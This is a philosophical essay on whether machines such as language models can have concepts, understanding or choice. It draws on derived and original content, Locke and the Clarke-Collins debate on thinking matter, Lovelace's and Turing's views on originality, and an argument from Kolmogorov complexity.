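# Concepts, understanding and choice in computers: what a machine's representations can settle

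## The question and the terms it needs

Whether a computer can have concepts, understand anything or make a choice is an old question in the philosophy of mind. People now ask it mostly about language models, the programs behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT. Much of the debate is about representations, which are states that stand for other things. For example, a pattern of switches in a computer can stand for a letter, and a number in a chess program can stand for the value of a position. Some philosophers and engineers see the beginnings of thought in such states. Others object that a computer is only matter that people have arranged, or that its states stand for something only because people interpret them that way. These are separate objections, and answering one may not answer the other.

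### Two arguments against the machine

The first argument, about making things, depends on the idea of wholesale creation, which means making something from nothing rather than by arranging what already exists.

1. A computer is rearranged matter.
2. Rearranging matter creates nothing wholesale.
3. So a computer cannot create concepts or choices.

The blog post *Machines Can't Learn (Universals)* gives a plain modern version of the argument, using an imaginary enormous abacus driven by steam and wooden gears. With more wheels, the abacus might simulate an animal and respond to stimuli, but "in the end all we have is a pile of wood", without understanding or free will.

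As it stands, the conclusion does not follow. A carpenter can make a new table without creating any wood. The argument needs a further premise, that a concept or a choice, unlike a table, cannot be made from existing materials, and it is hard to apply that premise only to machines. The English philosopher John Locke, in his *Essay Concerning Human Understanding* of 1690, wrote that human power over things "reaches no farther than to compound and divide the materials" already at hand. He thought people could no more make a new simple idea, such as a taste they had never experienced, than a new particle of matter. If combining old materials counts as creating a concept, the second step does not prevent a computer from creating one; if it does not count, humans seem unable to create concepts either.

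This is a parity reply, which answers an objection to machines by arguing that it applies equally to human brains or minds. The reply does not establish that computers create concepts, and someone who holds that human minds are more than arranged matter can reject it. But researchers who study human learning also take the worry behind the objection seriously. As the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains in its entry on concepts, if learning only recombined existing concepts, no learner could come to think anything those concepts could not already express.

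The second argument is about where meaning comes from.

1. A computer's states have only derived content: they are about something because someone uses, designs or reads them that way.
2. Understanding and choice need original content, which a state has without borrowing it from anyone's interpretation or purpose.
3. So a computer has neither understanding nor choice.

Here the conclusion does follow, so a critic has to reject a premise. The hardware gives the first premise some support, because nothing in a row of switches favours one reading of its state over another. Müller (2025), in *Philosophy of AI*, points out that switches in the state 1010110 could represent the letter V, the number 86, a shade of light gray or a shade of green.

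Dennett and Haugeland (1987), in *Intentionality*, trace how people come to accept the premise. An encyclopedia contains information only as a device for human use. A computer that holds the same text and answers typed questions still looks like a tool. If a computer has the goal of winning at chess, some of its states are about the position on the board, but people gave it that goal and use it as a toy. From such examples, people easily conclude that no artifact could ever have original content. Dennett and Haugeland call this a persuasive theme and "not really an argument", which seems right, because the examples show that some artifacts get their content from people, and the general claim needs a reason why all of them must.

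A recent version is about language models. In *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, Keshet (2026) argues that moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments, and that such an agent needs both original content and the capacity to take its actions as its own. He claims that language models have neither, so they lack the kind of free will that responsibility requires. His conclusion is mainly about responsibility. Someone who showed that a language model has original content would still have to address the second condition, that the model can take its actions as its own.

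### A wrong thermometer and a wrong person

A thermometer reads 22°C in a room that is at 18°C. A person standing beside it wrongly believes that the room is at 22°C.

A representation is a state of a system that stands for something else and guides what the system does. The belief qualifies easily, since it is why the person takes off a sweater. The thermometer is a doubtful case, because nothing in it acts on the reading. Martínez (2025) makes the same point about tree rings in *Mental Representation*. An onlooker can count them to learn the tree's age, but nothing in the tree reads them. If someone wires the thermometer to a heater so that a reading of 22°C turns the heat off, the reading guides the device and meets the definition.

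Content is what a representation is about or what it represents as true, and it allows the representation to be correct or mistaken. The thermometer reading and the belief have the same content, that the room is at 22°C, and both are wrong by four degrees. (Philosophers call aboutness "intentionality", which has nothing special to do with having an intention.) The possibility of error separates content from mere indication. Smoke means fire in the sense that, in the right conditions, smoke occurs only where there was a fire. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* uses the usual term for this, natural meaning, and notes that it leaves no room for falsehood. In this sense, the liquid in the thermometer indicates whatever pushed it up, perhaps a nearby lamp. The reading is wrong about the room only given a standard that ties the mark "22" to the room's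 temperature.

The thermometer's maker and users set the standard for a correct reading. If the maker had printed 18 where 22 now stands, the same column at the same height would be right. Content that depends on makers and users in this way is called derived content, and the percent sign and the red octagon at a road junction have it too. The person's belief seems different, because it is about the room's temperature without anyone having agreed on a convention, and relabelling could not correct it. On the usual view, the belief has original content, which some authors call "intrinsic", though Dennett and Haugeland deny that even human thoughts have any.

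Keshet uses a thermometer at 22°C for the same contrast, and says that a device with an incorrect reading "is not mistaken but malfunctioning". But his definition of intrinsic content requires both that the content be independent of interpreters and that the state have meaning for the subject that has it. A state can meet the first requirement without meeting the second. Causal theories of content try to explain how a physical state could be about dogs because of its causal connections with dogs, with no interpreter involved, and they do not require that anyone first grasp the state's meaning. According to the same Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, such theories presuppose that a genuinely thinking robot would need internal parts with original content, and that purely physical conditions could supply it. Their defenders can therefore accept the second premise of the argument about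 meaning and still deny that the first must hold of every machine. But if "original" already means "understood by its subject", the second premise is true by definition, and the first assumes much of what the argument is meant to prove.

A concept is a reusable element of thought, such as ROOM or TEMPERATURE, that can enter many different beliefs. Someone who thinks that the room is warm and the street is cold can also think that the room is cold and the street is warm. Many theorists treat this capacity for recombination as a mark of having concepts, and they call the requirement the generality constraint. The thermometer fails it because it has only one subject and one scale. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Concepts* (2005) sets out three views of what concepts are: mental representations, abilities (such as telling cats from other things and drawing inferences about them), or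 abstract objects that serve as the meanings of words. The first view is the default in cognitive science and the one that gives experimenters something to look for inside a machine.

On that first view, a belief is a representation that plays a certain causal role. It combines with other beliefs to produce new ones, and with desires to produce action. Someone who believes the room is at 22°C may conclude that the heating works and decide to leave it alone. The thermometer's reading has the same content but none of these effects.

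An intention has content of another kind. Martínez separates indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which serves to get something done. Suppose the person learns the truth and resolves to bring the room up to 22°C. While the room stays at 18°C, the intention is unfulfilled but not false. The set point of a heating system also has imperative content. An intention in the full sense seems to involve more. In Keshet's example of a promise, the person who means to keep it can later recognize success or failure, and can own or repudiate the commitment.

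### How a language model works

A language model is a neural network that developers train to predict the next token, which is a word or part of a word. Its behaviour depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, the weights. In training, the network receives passages from an enormous body of text and computes a probability for every possible next token. The training program then adjusts the weights to reduce a penalty, the negative logarithm of the probability the network gave to the actual next token. Developers usually train the model further on sample answers to instructions and on human preferences between answers. *Six misconceptions about large language models* (Lin, 2026) emphasizes that this further training changes the same weights. After that the weights stay fixed. When someone uses the model, the network turns the text so far into successive layers of intermediate numbers,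 the activations, and finally into a score $z_i$ for each token. The softmax function converts the scores into probabilities, $p_i = e^{z_i/T} / \sum_j e^{z_j/T}$, where a lower temperature $T$ favours the highest scores more strongly. Three candidates with scores of 2, 1 and 0 get probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09 at $T = 1$, and about 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02 at $T = 0.5$. The program draws one token according to these probabilities (or simply takes the most probable one), adds it to the text and repeats the computation.

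Keshet concludes from this description that the model's competence comes from pattern recognition and involves no grasp of meaning, since the training objective encodes statistical regularities in language and doesn't include truth or understanding. This inference is too quick, because the objective rewards good predictions but leaves open how the network makes them. Lin describes the general error as confusing the training objective with the resulting system, and he holds that trained models encode rich internal representations. Experimenters can investigate whether a given model represents a given thing by studying its activations.

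### Senses of "understanding" and "choice"

In the least demanding sense, understanding means using information appropriately. Lin calls this functional understanding and finds a good deal of it in current models, within bounded domains. A more demanding sense requires a grasp of what the information is about. A heating controller uses temperature information well enough for its one task, but hardly anyone would say that it grasps what heat is. The most demanding sense also requires the grasp to be conscious, meaning that there is something it is like to have it. Lin denies that language models have human-like understanding, arguing that they lack a body, continuous learning and a stable internal state.

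The argument from derived content seems to apply quite differently to each sense of understanding. Thin understanding does not obviously need original content, since the controller works with a scale its makers supplied. Grasping what a state is about plausibly does need it. Conscious grasp may need both original content and something more that no theory of content provides by itself.

"Choice" also has thinner and fuller senses. In the thin sense it is selection among options, which machines do all the time. A program built on decision theory weights the value of each possible outcome by its probability and takes the action with the highest total. A language model's sampling step is also a selection. Keshet objects that a random draw adds unpredictability but no authorship. He holds that to choose, in the sense he cares about, an agent must act for reasons that it recognizes as reasons.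 He is surely right that the draw is not a choice of that kind. But the network computes how likely each continuation is before the draw, and facts about sampling do not settle whether that computation ever responds to reasons.

The most demanding sense of choice requires the agent to be the ultimate source of the act, which philosophers call sourcehood. Humans may not meet this condition either. Müller notes that people act on preferences they can't just decide to replace, and that philosophers disagree about whether anyone truly causes their own preferences. Failing this condition therefore doesn't show that a machine falls short of human choice.

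### What a representation could settle

Suppose an experimenter finds a state inside a program that stands for the number three and guides what the program does. One could treat this state as sufficient for understanding, so that nothing more is needed, or as necessary, so that a system without it could not understand. One could also treat it only as evidence, which makes understanding more likely but does not guarantee it. Müller distinguishes between sufficient and necessary conditions in the case of the Turing Test, which a machine passes if a questioner cannot tell its typed conversation from a person's. Turing very likely meant passing to be sufficient for intelligence but not necessary, since a person or animal that cannot type would fail.

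A representation that guides behaviour well across many tasks is nearly sufficient for thin understanding, because thin understanding means little more than that. Judging by the heating controller, it is not sufficient for understanding in the demanding senses.

Having a belief may not require a representation with the same content. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on concepts gives two examples from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. Most people believe that zebras do not wear overcoats in the wild, although they have never considered the matter. It can also be sensible to say that a chess computer thinks it is good to bring its queen out early, even when no state in its program has that content. If such cases are real beliefs, then failing to find a matching representation does not show that a belief is absent.

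A representation is weaker evidence of understanding if systems without understanding often have it too. Many simple devices have a state that merely represents temperature, so such a state is weak evidence. A state would be stronger evidence if it could recombine with others, as the generality constraint requires, and could be wrong by a standard that no user supplied. Even then, it would bear mainly on the argument about meaning. The argument about creation also depends on whether the machine made the concept or received it from the people who built it and wrote its training text. Answering that requires knowing the representation's history as well as its present use.

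## Locke, Clarke and Collins on whether matter can think

The argument from rearranged matter depends on the premise that concepts and choices, unlike tables, cannot come from existing materials. English philosophers around 1700 worked out two possible versions of this premise. Their main concerns were God and the immortality of the soul, but they had to settle whether unthinking parts, put together in the right way, could make something that thinks.

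### What unthinking matter could produce

In Book IV, chapter x of the *Essay*, Locke tries to prove that God exists. He reasons that nothing comes from nothing, so something must have existed from eternity. Since people think, whatever first produced them must account for their thinking. He then argues that this eternal thing could not have been matter. A pebble alone in the universe would stay forever "a dead inactive Lump". Even if it moved, it would not think, and grinding it finer would not help, because tiny particles push and resist one another just as big ones do. Hanck (2022), in *Locke's Composition Principle and the Argument for God's Immateriality*, reads this as a reply to the Roman poet Lucretius, who thought that the mind consists of especially small, smooth atoms.

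This argument rests on a principle that Connolly, in *Thinking Matter in Locke's Proof of God's Existence*, calls "containment": a cause must contain the powers of its effect. If an unthinking cause produced a thinker, the power of thought would have come from nothing, so Locke holds that unthinking matter can no more produce a thinker than nothing can produce matter. A cause can contain a power either by having that power or by having something greater. Locke needs the second option because he believes that an immaterial God made solid matter. Connolly points out the awkward result that God might then contain thought only in the second way, without actually thinking.

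Earlier in the same book, at IV.iii.6, Locke seems to undo all this by conceding that, for all anyone can tell, God may have given some systems of matter the power to think. His word for this is "superadd", which, as Duncan (2023) explains in *Locke and His Critics on the Possibility of Material Minds*, means adding a feature to those a thing already has. Locke thought it highly probable that the human soul is immaterial, but he did not claim to know it. Some early readers saw a contradiction, including Edward Stillingfleet, the Bishop of Worcester, who objected that Locke's case against a material God drew on the general idea of matter and so should count equally against material human minds.

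Connolly's solution is that "produce" has two meanings. Leather, string and rubber can make up a shoe, but only a person or a factory can manufacture one. On this reading, Locke denies that unthinking matter could bring a thinker into existence, but leaves open that matter might *be* a thinker once something that can think has arranged it.

This fits both passages, but it makes containment useless as an argument against thinking computers, because the principle requires only that the maker of a thinker be able to think, and engineers can. Locke did believe that people cannot make thinking things from the materials around them, but Connolly describes this as an empirical belief. Hanck also cites an objection to the principle from the Locke scholar Matthew Stuart: if some arrangement of particles would think, then particles moving at random could in principle fall into that arrangement, given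 unlimited time. Connolly replies that minds produced by accident would be very bad at thinking. Anyone who believes that thinking animals evolved, without guidance, from unthinking matter has to give up containment in this form.

Hanck believes Locke relied on a stronger premise, which Hanck calls the Composition Principle. According to this principle, certain properties belong to a whole only because they belong to at least some of its parts. Just as an extended thing cannot consist entirely of unextended parts, a thinking thing cannot consist entirely of unthinking ones. An argument that machines cannot think needs a principle like this, because it applies no matter who arranges the parts. Locke never stated it outright, and Connolly and others read him differently. Samuel Clarke did state it, and had to defend it against a persistent critic, Anthony Collins.

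### Clarke against Collins

Clarke was a clergyman and a leading defender of Newton's physics. In 1706 the theologian Henry Dodwell published a book arguing that the soul is naturally mortal. Wolf (2019) writes in *Clarke's Rejection of Superadded Gravity in the Clarke-Collins Correspondence* that Clarke's long public answer relied on scripture and contained one philosophical argument that matter cannot think. Anthony Collins, a freethinker and friend of Locke's, attacked that argument. The two men exchanged five rounds of letters. Attfield (1977) reports in *Clarke, Collins and Compounds* that the letters ran to over 400 pages and went through six editions.

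Clarke began with separateness. Suppose that three hundred particles of matter lie a mile apart from one another. Could they be one conscious being? If not, it is hard to see why pushing them together should help, since they would still be three hundred things. Collins asked why God could not superadd thought to a whole system of particles. Clarke answered with a general principle about wholes and parts, and his argument then looked roughly like this:

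1. Every material thing has parts, or at least God could divide it into parts.
2. Any real quality of a thing with parts is the sum or result of qualities of the same kind in those parts.
3. Consciousness is not the sum or result of qualities of the same kind in particles of matter.
4. So consciousness is not a real quality of any material thing.

Clarke supported the second step by noting that the size of a body is the sum of the sizes of its parts, and he said the same of motion. He supported the third by arguing that if consciousness worked this way, a person would contain as many consciousnesses as particles, which he thought absurd.

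The second step seems to have obvious counterexamples. Sugar is sweet and magnets attract iron, but nobody supposes that their smallest particles are sweet or magnetic. Clarke replied that such properties are not real qualities of bodies. Heat, colour, smell, taste and sound, he said, are effects that bodies have on a perceiver. Magnetism is only a name for certain motions, and gravity is only a name for the regular effect of another being, which he took to be God, acting constantly on matter. That left size, shape, solidity and motion as the real qualities, and these seemed to obey the rule.

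Gravity mattered in this debate because Locke had cited it as visible proof that God can give matter powers beyond anything in our idea of matter. Collins suggested that God had placed gravity in matter at the start and then left matter to act by itself. Clarke called this a great mistake and asked what makes an unsupported stone begin to fall. Wolf explains that Clarke took gravitation to be the regular change in how bodies move, so for him, treating it as a power inside the stone confuses an effect with its cause.

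In his central reply of 1707, which Barham and Keck reprint in *Does Matter Think?*, Collins calls Clarke's sorting an argument from ignorance. Clarke had listed the powers of matter he knew about and concluded that there could be no others, but he needed to prove that no others are possible. Without that proof, different particles might have different powers, and these might unite into a power of a new kind. A piece of a clock is not a clock, and a substance that tastes sweet may lose that power when its parts are separated. Similarly, each particle of a brain might contribute to thinking without itself being conscious. Collins also anticipates the charge that the new power would come from nothing, and replies that its cause is the powers of the parts acting together. This is a good answer to containment as well, at least for anyone who accepts that a cause can consist of many things in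 a particular arrangement.

Later in the exchange, Collins tried, less successfully, to say exactly where Clarke's principle goes wrong. He agreed that the shape of a body consists of the shapes of its parts, and that its motion consists of their motions. But he argued that shape is a broad kind with many species, and a round body need not have round parts. Likewise, if consciousness is one species of motion, a conscious brain could have parts that move in other, unconscious ways. Clarke replied that the arcs of a circle are already the right sort of thing to make a circle, because they follow the same curve, and asked how motion could be the right sort of thing to make consciousness. He also quoted Thomas Hobbes, a thoroughgoing materialist, who had written that motion can only ever result in more motion. Collins needed to make it believable that consciousness is a kind of motion, and Attfield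 judges that he failed.

Collins's best objection started from Clarke's belief that the soul takes up space. Collins argued that God could then divide the soul, so it has parts and, by Clarke's own argument, cannot be conscious. Clarke answered that a thing can take up space and still be impossible to tear apart, as the parts of space are. Collins replied that God could then make a piece of matter that is impossible to tear apart, and that it could think.

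### Why the clock is a counterexample

Clarke's principle holds for some qualities. The weight of a horse and cart is the sum of the weights of the horse, the wheels and the bodywork, or $W = w_1 + w_2 + \dots + w_n$. Many other qualities depend on how the parts fit together, so their general form is $Q = f(q_1, \dots, q_n; R)$, where $R$ describes the arrangement. Clarke could accept that arrangement matters, since arcs form a circle only when they are placed correctly. But his principle also requires $Q$ to always be the same kind of quality as the $q$'s, which the formula doesn't guarantee.

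If someone takes a clock apart, the pieces together weigh as much as the clock did, but they no longer tell the time, and no wheel or spring keeps a small share of that ability. Clarke could say that telling the time is only a name for certain motions and their effect on whoever looks at the dial. Attfield thinks this reply commits Clarke to denying too much. A horse can run, but powers to run in its nerves and muscles don't explain its ability to do so. If Clarke keeps his principle by denying that such powers exist, he also has to deny the existence of anything to which they are essential, including every living creature.

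The clockmaker created no brass, so no wholesale creation took place. But there is now something in the world that can tell the time. "Rearranging matter creates nothing" is therefore true if it means that no new matter appears, and false if it means that no new powers do. (It is a further question whether a machine *originates* what it produces, which Ada Lovelace denied of Charles Babbage's Analytical Engine in 1843.)

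John McCarthy, one of the founders of artificial intelligence research, took Collins's side on this point. In his notes *Artificial Intelligence and the Clarke-Collins Correspondence* (1989), he writes that engineers are always building systems with properties their parts lack, and that nobody has found a better example than the clock. He adds that anyone proposing an explanation of vision now has to say how the mechanism is built from more elementary parts. This is nearly the opposite of what Clarke asked for, since a part of the brain that could itself see would leave vision unexplained.

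McCarthy also describes programs that used television cameras to control robot arms and stored facts about the world as sentences of logic. He calls them candidates for what Clarke may have meant by "Memory" and "Judgment". He claims only that AI has a little to contribute to the dispute, and he concedes that the science of his day could not conclusively rule out an immaterial soul behind the higher mental processes.

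### Two kinds of emergence, and the case of consciousness

Philosophers now call a power of this sort emergent. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Anthony Collins* finds the term strikingly appropriate to his view, although George Henry Lewes was the first to use it in a philosophical sense, in 1875. The word covers two different claims. A power is *weakly* emergent if the parts lack it but it follows from the parts, their arrangement and the ordinary laws of nature, however hard it is to deduce. It is *strongly* emergent if it depends on the parts but would not follow even from complete knowledge of all three. The Sage Encyclopaedia of the Mind's *Emergence* (2013) gives a definition close to the strong one, on which basic physics determines emergent properties but they cannot be deduced from it.

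A clock's ability to tell the time is weakly emergent, because someone who understood the gears could predict it. This one case refutes Clarke's principle as a claim about all wholes. It does not show that consciousness is also weakly emergent, so a defender of Clarke can give up the general claim and argue that consciousness is a special case.

Galen Strawson, a contemporary philosopher whom Hanck quotes, takes nearly this position. He says chalk could come from cheese because both are the same stuff at the subatomic level, but "you can't make experience from something wholly non-experiential". The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Hard Problem of Consciousness* gives the usual argument for treating consciousness differently, which is a reasonable one. Someone could explain what a conscious mind does, how it changes and how its parts fit together, and it would still make sense to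 ask why it is conscious. Once someone has explained those things about a clock, there seems to be nothing left to ask.

Retreating to the narrower principle does little for the case against machines in particular. Strawson thinks human beings are wholly material and conscious, so he concludes that at least some of the basic ingredients of matter already involve experience. Computers presumably contain the same ingredients. If consciousness is strongly emergent instead, then certain arrangements of matter give rise to it in a way that nobody could predict from the parts. Brains would be among those arrangements, and studying individual transistors could not establish whether any computer was one too. The narrower principle also applies to understanding only in the sense that requires conscious grasp, and to choice only if choice requires consciousness. It gives no reason to doubt that a machine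 could use information appropriately or select among options.

### The mill and the abacus

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consciousness* summarizes a thought experiment from section 17 of the *Monadology* by Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz, who also debated Clarke. In it, a brain is so enlarged that a visitor could walk around inside it, as one walks through a mill. The visitor could observe all the mechanical operations, which for Leibniz are all there is to the brain physically, but would nowhere see a conscious thought.

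The example shows that inspecting the parts of a brain one by one would not reveal any thoughts, but it doesn't show that the brain isn't thinking. A visitor to an enlarged calculating machine would see wheels turning and would not see any multiplication, even though the machine was multiplying. To discover that, the visitor would have to work out how the wheels affect one another and what their positions stand for. Leibniz's defenders will say that thought is different, because no amount of working out would lead from the machinery to a conscious thought. That may be right, but it is the same claim about consciousness as before, and the mill makes it more vivid without giving any further reason to believe it. Locke would not have accepted the inference in any case, because he held that our failure to understand how something could happen does not prove it impossible. Connolly uses this point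 to distinguish Locke's remarks about colliding particles from Leibniz's mill.

The wooden abacus in *Machines Can't Learn (Universals)*, by William Briggs, is a modern counterpart to the mill. Briggs lets positions of the beads stand for Chinese words and their Nepali equivalents. The abacus can improve through training, with one bead sliding up for every successful translation and down for every failure. He grants that this is learning in a weak sense. He then supposes that knowing is a material process and that someone adds a unit to do it. He admits that he has no idea how the unit would work, but he is sure that it would consist of more beads and slides, which would make the abacus a bigger pile of wood.

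This fails as a general argument for the same reason Clarke's does. Briggs describes how the knowing-unit looks but not how it works, and even a clock is just a pile of brass if we ignore what the arrangement of its parts does.

Briggs also makes a better argument. People can see that if A is greater than B and B is greater than C, then A is greater than C, whatever the numbers, while the abacus can only test particular numbers or hold beads in a position that we read as the theorem. He is right that checking cases, however many, is not the same as grasping why a rule must hold. But people don't grasp the rule by checking infinitely many cases either. They reason in a finite number of steps, which a machine can follow too. Whether it understands them depends on whether its symbols mean anything to it, and the amount of wood doesn't affect that.

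### The parity reply and the dualist's answer

Several readers objected below the post. When Briggs wrote that the abacus has no intellect or will, one answered, "According to the materialists, neither do you." Another asked what would change if the abacus were flesh and blood. Both were arguing from parity. Human brains also seem to consist of unthinking parts, so either such parts can make up a thinker or people do not think.

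A dualist, who holds that the mind is something more than the body, can reject the comparison. Clarke would have replied that brains may consist of unthinking parts, but the brain is not what thinks, or at least not all of it. This reply is consistent, but the dualist then needs an independent reason to believe in an immaterial mind, and cannot find one in the general principle about parts and wholes if clocks are an exception to it. Locke added that immateriality would not make thinking any easier to understand. "Pray tell me how you conceive cogitation in an unsolid created substance," he wrote in reply to one critic. He found it equally hard to conceive in a solid one.

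The other parity reply, from Locke's *Of Simple Ideas*, a chapter in Book II of the *Essay*, is that human minds cannot make new simple ideas either. (Jerry Fodor, a twentieth-century philosopher, defended a related limit on learning new concepts.) The dualist's answer does not rebut this reply, because the limit is on what a mind can do with its materials and applies to an immaterial soul as much as to a brain. If a computer cannot create concepts because it only recombines what it was given, then on Locke's account a soul cannot create them either.

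The dualist can still object that people receive simple ideas through their senses and by noticing the workings of their own minds, while Briggs's abacus apparently receives none. This objection is more serious, but it is now about receiving ideas rather than creating them. Locke said that a person who unites old ideas makes "new complex ideas", and by that standard a machine could make them too, provided it had any ideas to unite.

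## The Analytical Engine and whether computation produces anything new

A clock shows that arranging parts can produce new powers. Someone can accept this and still object that a computer adds nothing of its own, because its output was already contained in the instructions people gave it. Ada Lovelace gave the best-known version of this objection in 1843, a century before the first electronic computers.

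### Lovelace's Note G

Charles Babbage designed the Analytical Engine but never built it. It would have been a mechanical general-purpose computer that took its instructions from punched cards. Lovelace translated a French account of the design by Luigi Menabrea and added long notes. She begins the last one, Note G, by warning readers against exaggerated ideas of the machine's powers. The Engine, she wrote, "has no pretensions whatever to originate anything", but it could do "whatever we know how to order it to perform". It could follow an analysis but could not anticipate any mathematical truth, and its role was to make available what people already knew. She then spends most of the note setting out, operation by operation, how the Engine would calculate the Bernoulli numbers, a sequence of fractions used in many parts of mathematics.

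Lovelace allowed that the Engine could produce new results. In Note F she points out that it can work out a formula nobody has worked out before, provided someone knows which operations to carry out. One of her examples is the moon's motion, where three astronomers had published values for about 295 of the numbers that describe its irregularities and agreed exactly on only 101. She expected the Engine to remove such errors. She also imagined making up formulas arbitrarily and having the Engine work out results that nobody would otherwise have thought of obtaining, though she doubted that this would be of much practical use. She thought people had to supply the series of steps, even if they did not know where the steps would lead.

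### Turing's replies

Alan Turing (1950) discussed "Lady Lovelace's Objection" in the paper that introduced the Turing Test. He agreed with the physicist Douglas Hartree that Lovelace had no evidence that machines could think for themselves but had not claimed to show it was impossible. He added an argument that he thought had probably not occurred to her. The Engine was a universal computer, so with enough storage and speed and the right program, it could mimic any other digital machine. If some digital machine can originate things, then the Engine, though mechanical, could at least have imitated it with the right program.

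Turing then considered a variant of the objection, that a machine can never "take us by surprise". He wrote that machines often surprised him, usually because he had been careless in calculating what they would do. He expected a critic to reply that the machine deserves no credit for such surprises, and he did not expect to silence this critic. His explanation of why people believe the objection is more valuable. He thought they assume that anyone who knows a fact immediately knows all its consequences. If that were true, there would be no merit in "the mere working out of consequences". But a person can understand a description completely and still have work to do. Elsewhere in the paper, Turing mentions the problem of finding a number between 50 and 200 that equals the square of the sum of its digits. Few people see at once that the answer is 81.

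Turing's other reply is that machines can learn. He proposed writing a program that imitates a child's mind and then educating it. Rewards would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and punishments less likely. The teacher would also need some language for giving instructions, because rewards and punishments alone convey so little. Turing had tried teaching one such machine a few things, but he considered his method too unorthodox for the experiment to count as a real success. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be largely ignorant of what was going on inside it, whereas someone who programs an ordinary calculation tries to have a clear picture of the machine's state at every moment. He therefore found it strange to insist that a machine can only do what people know how to order it to do.

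Developers of language models know the training procedure exactly, but they do not write the operations that the trained network performs, and they mostly do not know what those operations are. Lovelace's reason for claiming that the Analytical Engine could not originate anything therefore no longer applies. A critic can still say that everything a network produces comes from its training text and its developers' decisions. Turing's answer was that the same may be true of people, since nobody can be certain that their own original work did not grow from a seed planted by teaching. If he is right, originality cannot require freedom from other people's influence.

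### Surprise and originality

Delacroix (2021), in *Computing Machinery, Surprise and Originality*, argues that Turing shifted the subject from origination to surprise, which Lovelace never mentioned. A rainbow can surprise people without originating anything, and a friend's original theorem may come as no surprise. Delacroix also quotes a 1951 radio broadcast in which Turing explicitly linked surprise to origination. If a program did something interesting that its makers had not anticipated, he said, "I should be inclined to say that the machine had originated something". Delacroix objects that originality then depends on what the audience happened to expect.

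Delacroix is right that surprise is neither necessary nor sufficient for originality. Her criticism of Turing is a little harsh, because in the 1950 paper he presents surprise as a variant of Lovelace's point and returns to the point itself when he discusses learning, as she acknowledges.

Her own standard for originating something is much higher. She distinguishes operational autonomy, which a pupil who has mastered long division has, from creative autonomy, the ability to question and change the rules one has been given. She thinks a person needs creative autonomy to originate something, and also enough understanding of other people's expectations to challenge them while remaining intelligible. Some new practice must also grow out of the result.

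Delacroix applies this standard to move 37, which AlphaGo, a program for the board game Go, played in 2016. None of the experts had anticipated the move's value, and it made them reconsider their understanding of the game. In her view the experts, not AlphaGo, originated something when they recognized that the move undermined their strategic assumptions. She says AlphaGo merely made available what people already knew, because experts knew the rules well.

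The claim about the rules repeats the mistake that Turing identified. Experts knew the rules of Go, but they did not know that this move was good, and by Delacroix's estimate there were about $10^{170}$ possibilities to search. Her better argument is that AlphaGo was not trying to change how anyone thought about Go. This seems to be a real difference between AlphaGo and an innovative human player, but it gives no reason to credit the experts with the move. The experts developed a new understanding of strategy in response to a move that AlphaGo produced.

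The case suggests a distinction between new results and new concepts. A result is new if nobody had established it before, while a concept is new if it gives people or machines an element of thought that they lacked and can use elsewhere. A machine may produce a new result even when people supply the concept that makes sense of it.

### The Lovelace Test

In 2001 Selmer Bringsjord, Paul Bello and David Ferrucci proposed a replacement for the Turing Test, which they thought encouraged programmers to build tricksters. They called it the Lovelace Test. An artificial agent passes if it meets three conditions:

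1. It produces some output.
2. The output is not a hardware fluke, and the agent can repeat the process that led to it.
3. The agent's designer, or someone with the designer's knowledge and resources, cannot explain how the agent produced the output by appealing to its architecture, its stored knowledge and its basic functions.

Whether anything could pass the test depends on what "cannot explain" means. If it means that no explanation is possible even in principle, no digital machine could pass, however brilliant its work. A digital computer goes through a definite series of states, and a designer with a complete record and unlimited time could trace any output back through them. People would probably fail too, if a scientist with a complete record of someone's brain could do the same. They might pass if some human thoughts have no such explanation, but then the test depends on a disputed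 view of the mind.

If "cannot explain" only means that nobody can do so in practice, language models pass the test far too easily. Their developers cannot explain in detail how a network came to write a particular sonnet, whether the sonnet is dull or good. The result would also depend on the state of research, since the same model could pass this year and fail next year if engineers found better ways to read its activations.

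Turing described a program that raises the same problem. It used only 1,000 units of storage on the Manchester computer and answered any sixteen-figure number with another, and he defied anyone to learn enough from the replies to predict new ones. Turing could explain the program's output and outsiders could not, but that difference in what they knew tells us very little about whether the program was original.

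### The argument from information

Lovelace's objection also has a mathematical version, which uses Kolmogorov complexity and does not depend on what anyone expects or can explain. The complexity $K(x)$ of a string of symbols $x$ is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that prints $x$ and then stops. A million zeros have low complexity, because a very short program can print them. A million coin flips almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, because the shortest way to specify them is to list them. Changing the programming language changes these values by at most a fixed amount.

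Now suppose that a program $f$ takes $x$ as its input and produces the output $f(x)$. Then

$$K(f(x)) \le K(x) + K(f) + c,$$

where $c$ is a constant. To see why, take the shortest program that prints $x$ and join it to the shortest program for $f$, with a few extra bits to pass the result of one to the other. The combination prints $f(x)$, so the shortest program that prints $f(x)$ cannot be any longer. In this sense, an output never contains more information than the program and the input together, up to a constant.

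For example, the first million decimal digits of pi look random, and writing them out takes about 3.3 million bits, since each digit needs $\log_2 10 \approx 3.32$ bits. But a program of perhaps 500 characters can calculate them, so their complexity is at most about 4,000 bits. To get a billion digits, a programmer only has to change where the program stops, which adds about ten bits. By this measure, the extra 999 million digits contain almost nothing new.

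In *Natural Intelligence Creates Information; AI Processes It*, an October 2025 article on the website Mind Matters, Amigo uses this bound to argue that AI cannot create algorithmic information. He claims that human intelligence can, because earlier states of the world do not determine a free choice, and that a free choice between two equally likely options adds one bit. If an AI system solved quantum gravity, Amigo would call that a spectacular feat of computation but would still deny that the system had originated the purposes that guide discovery.

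However, the bound applies to any process that computes an output from an input. If the brain works that way, people cannot create algorithmic information either. Amigo accepts this, saying that on a strictly materialist view human choices add nothing "beyond what physics already entails". His contrast between people and machines therefore depends entirely on his premise about free will, since the mathematics would still hold if nobody had free will or if machines had it too.

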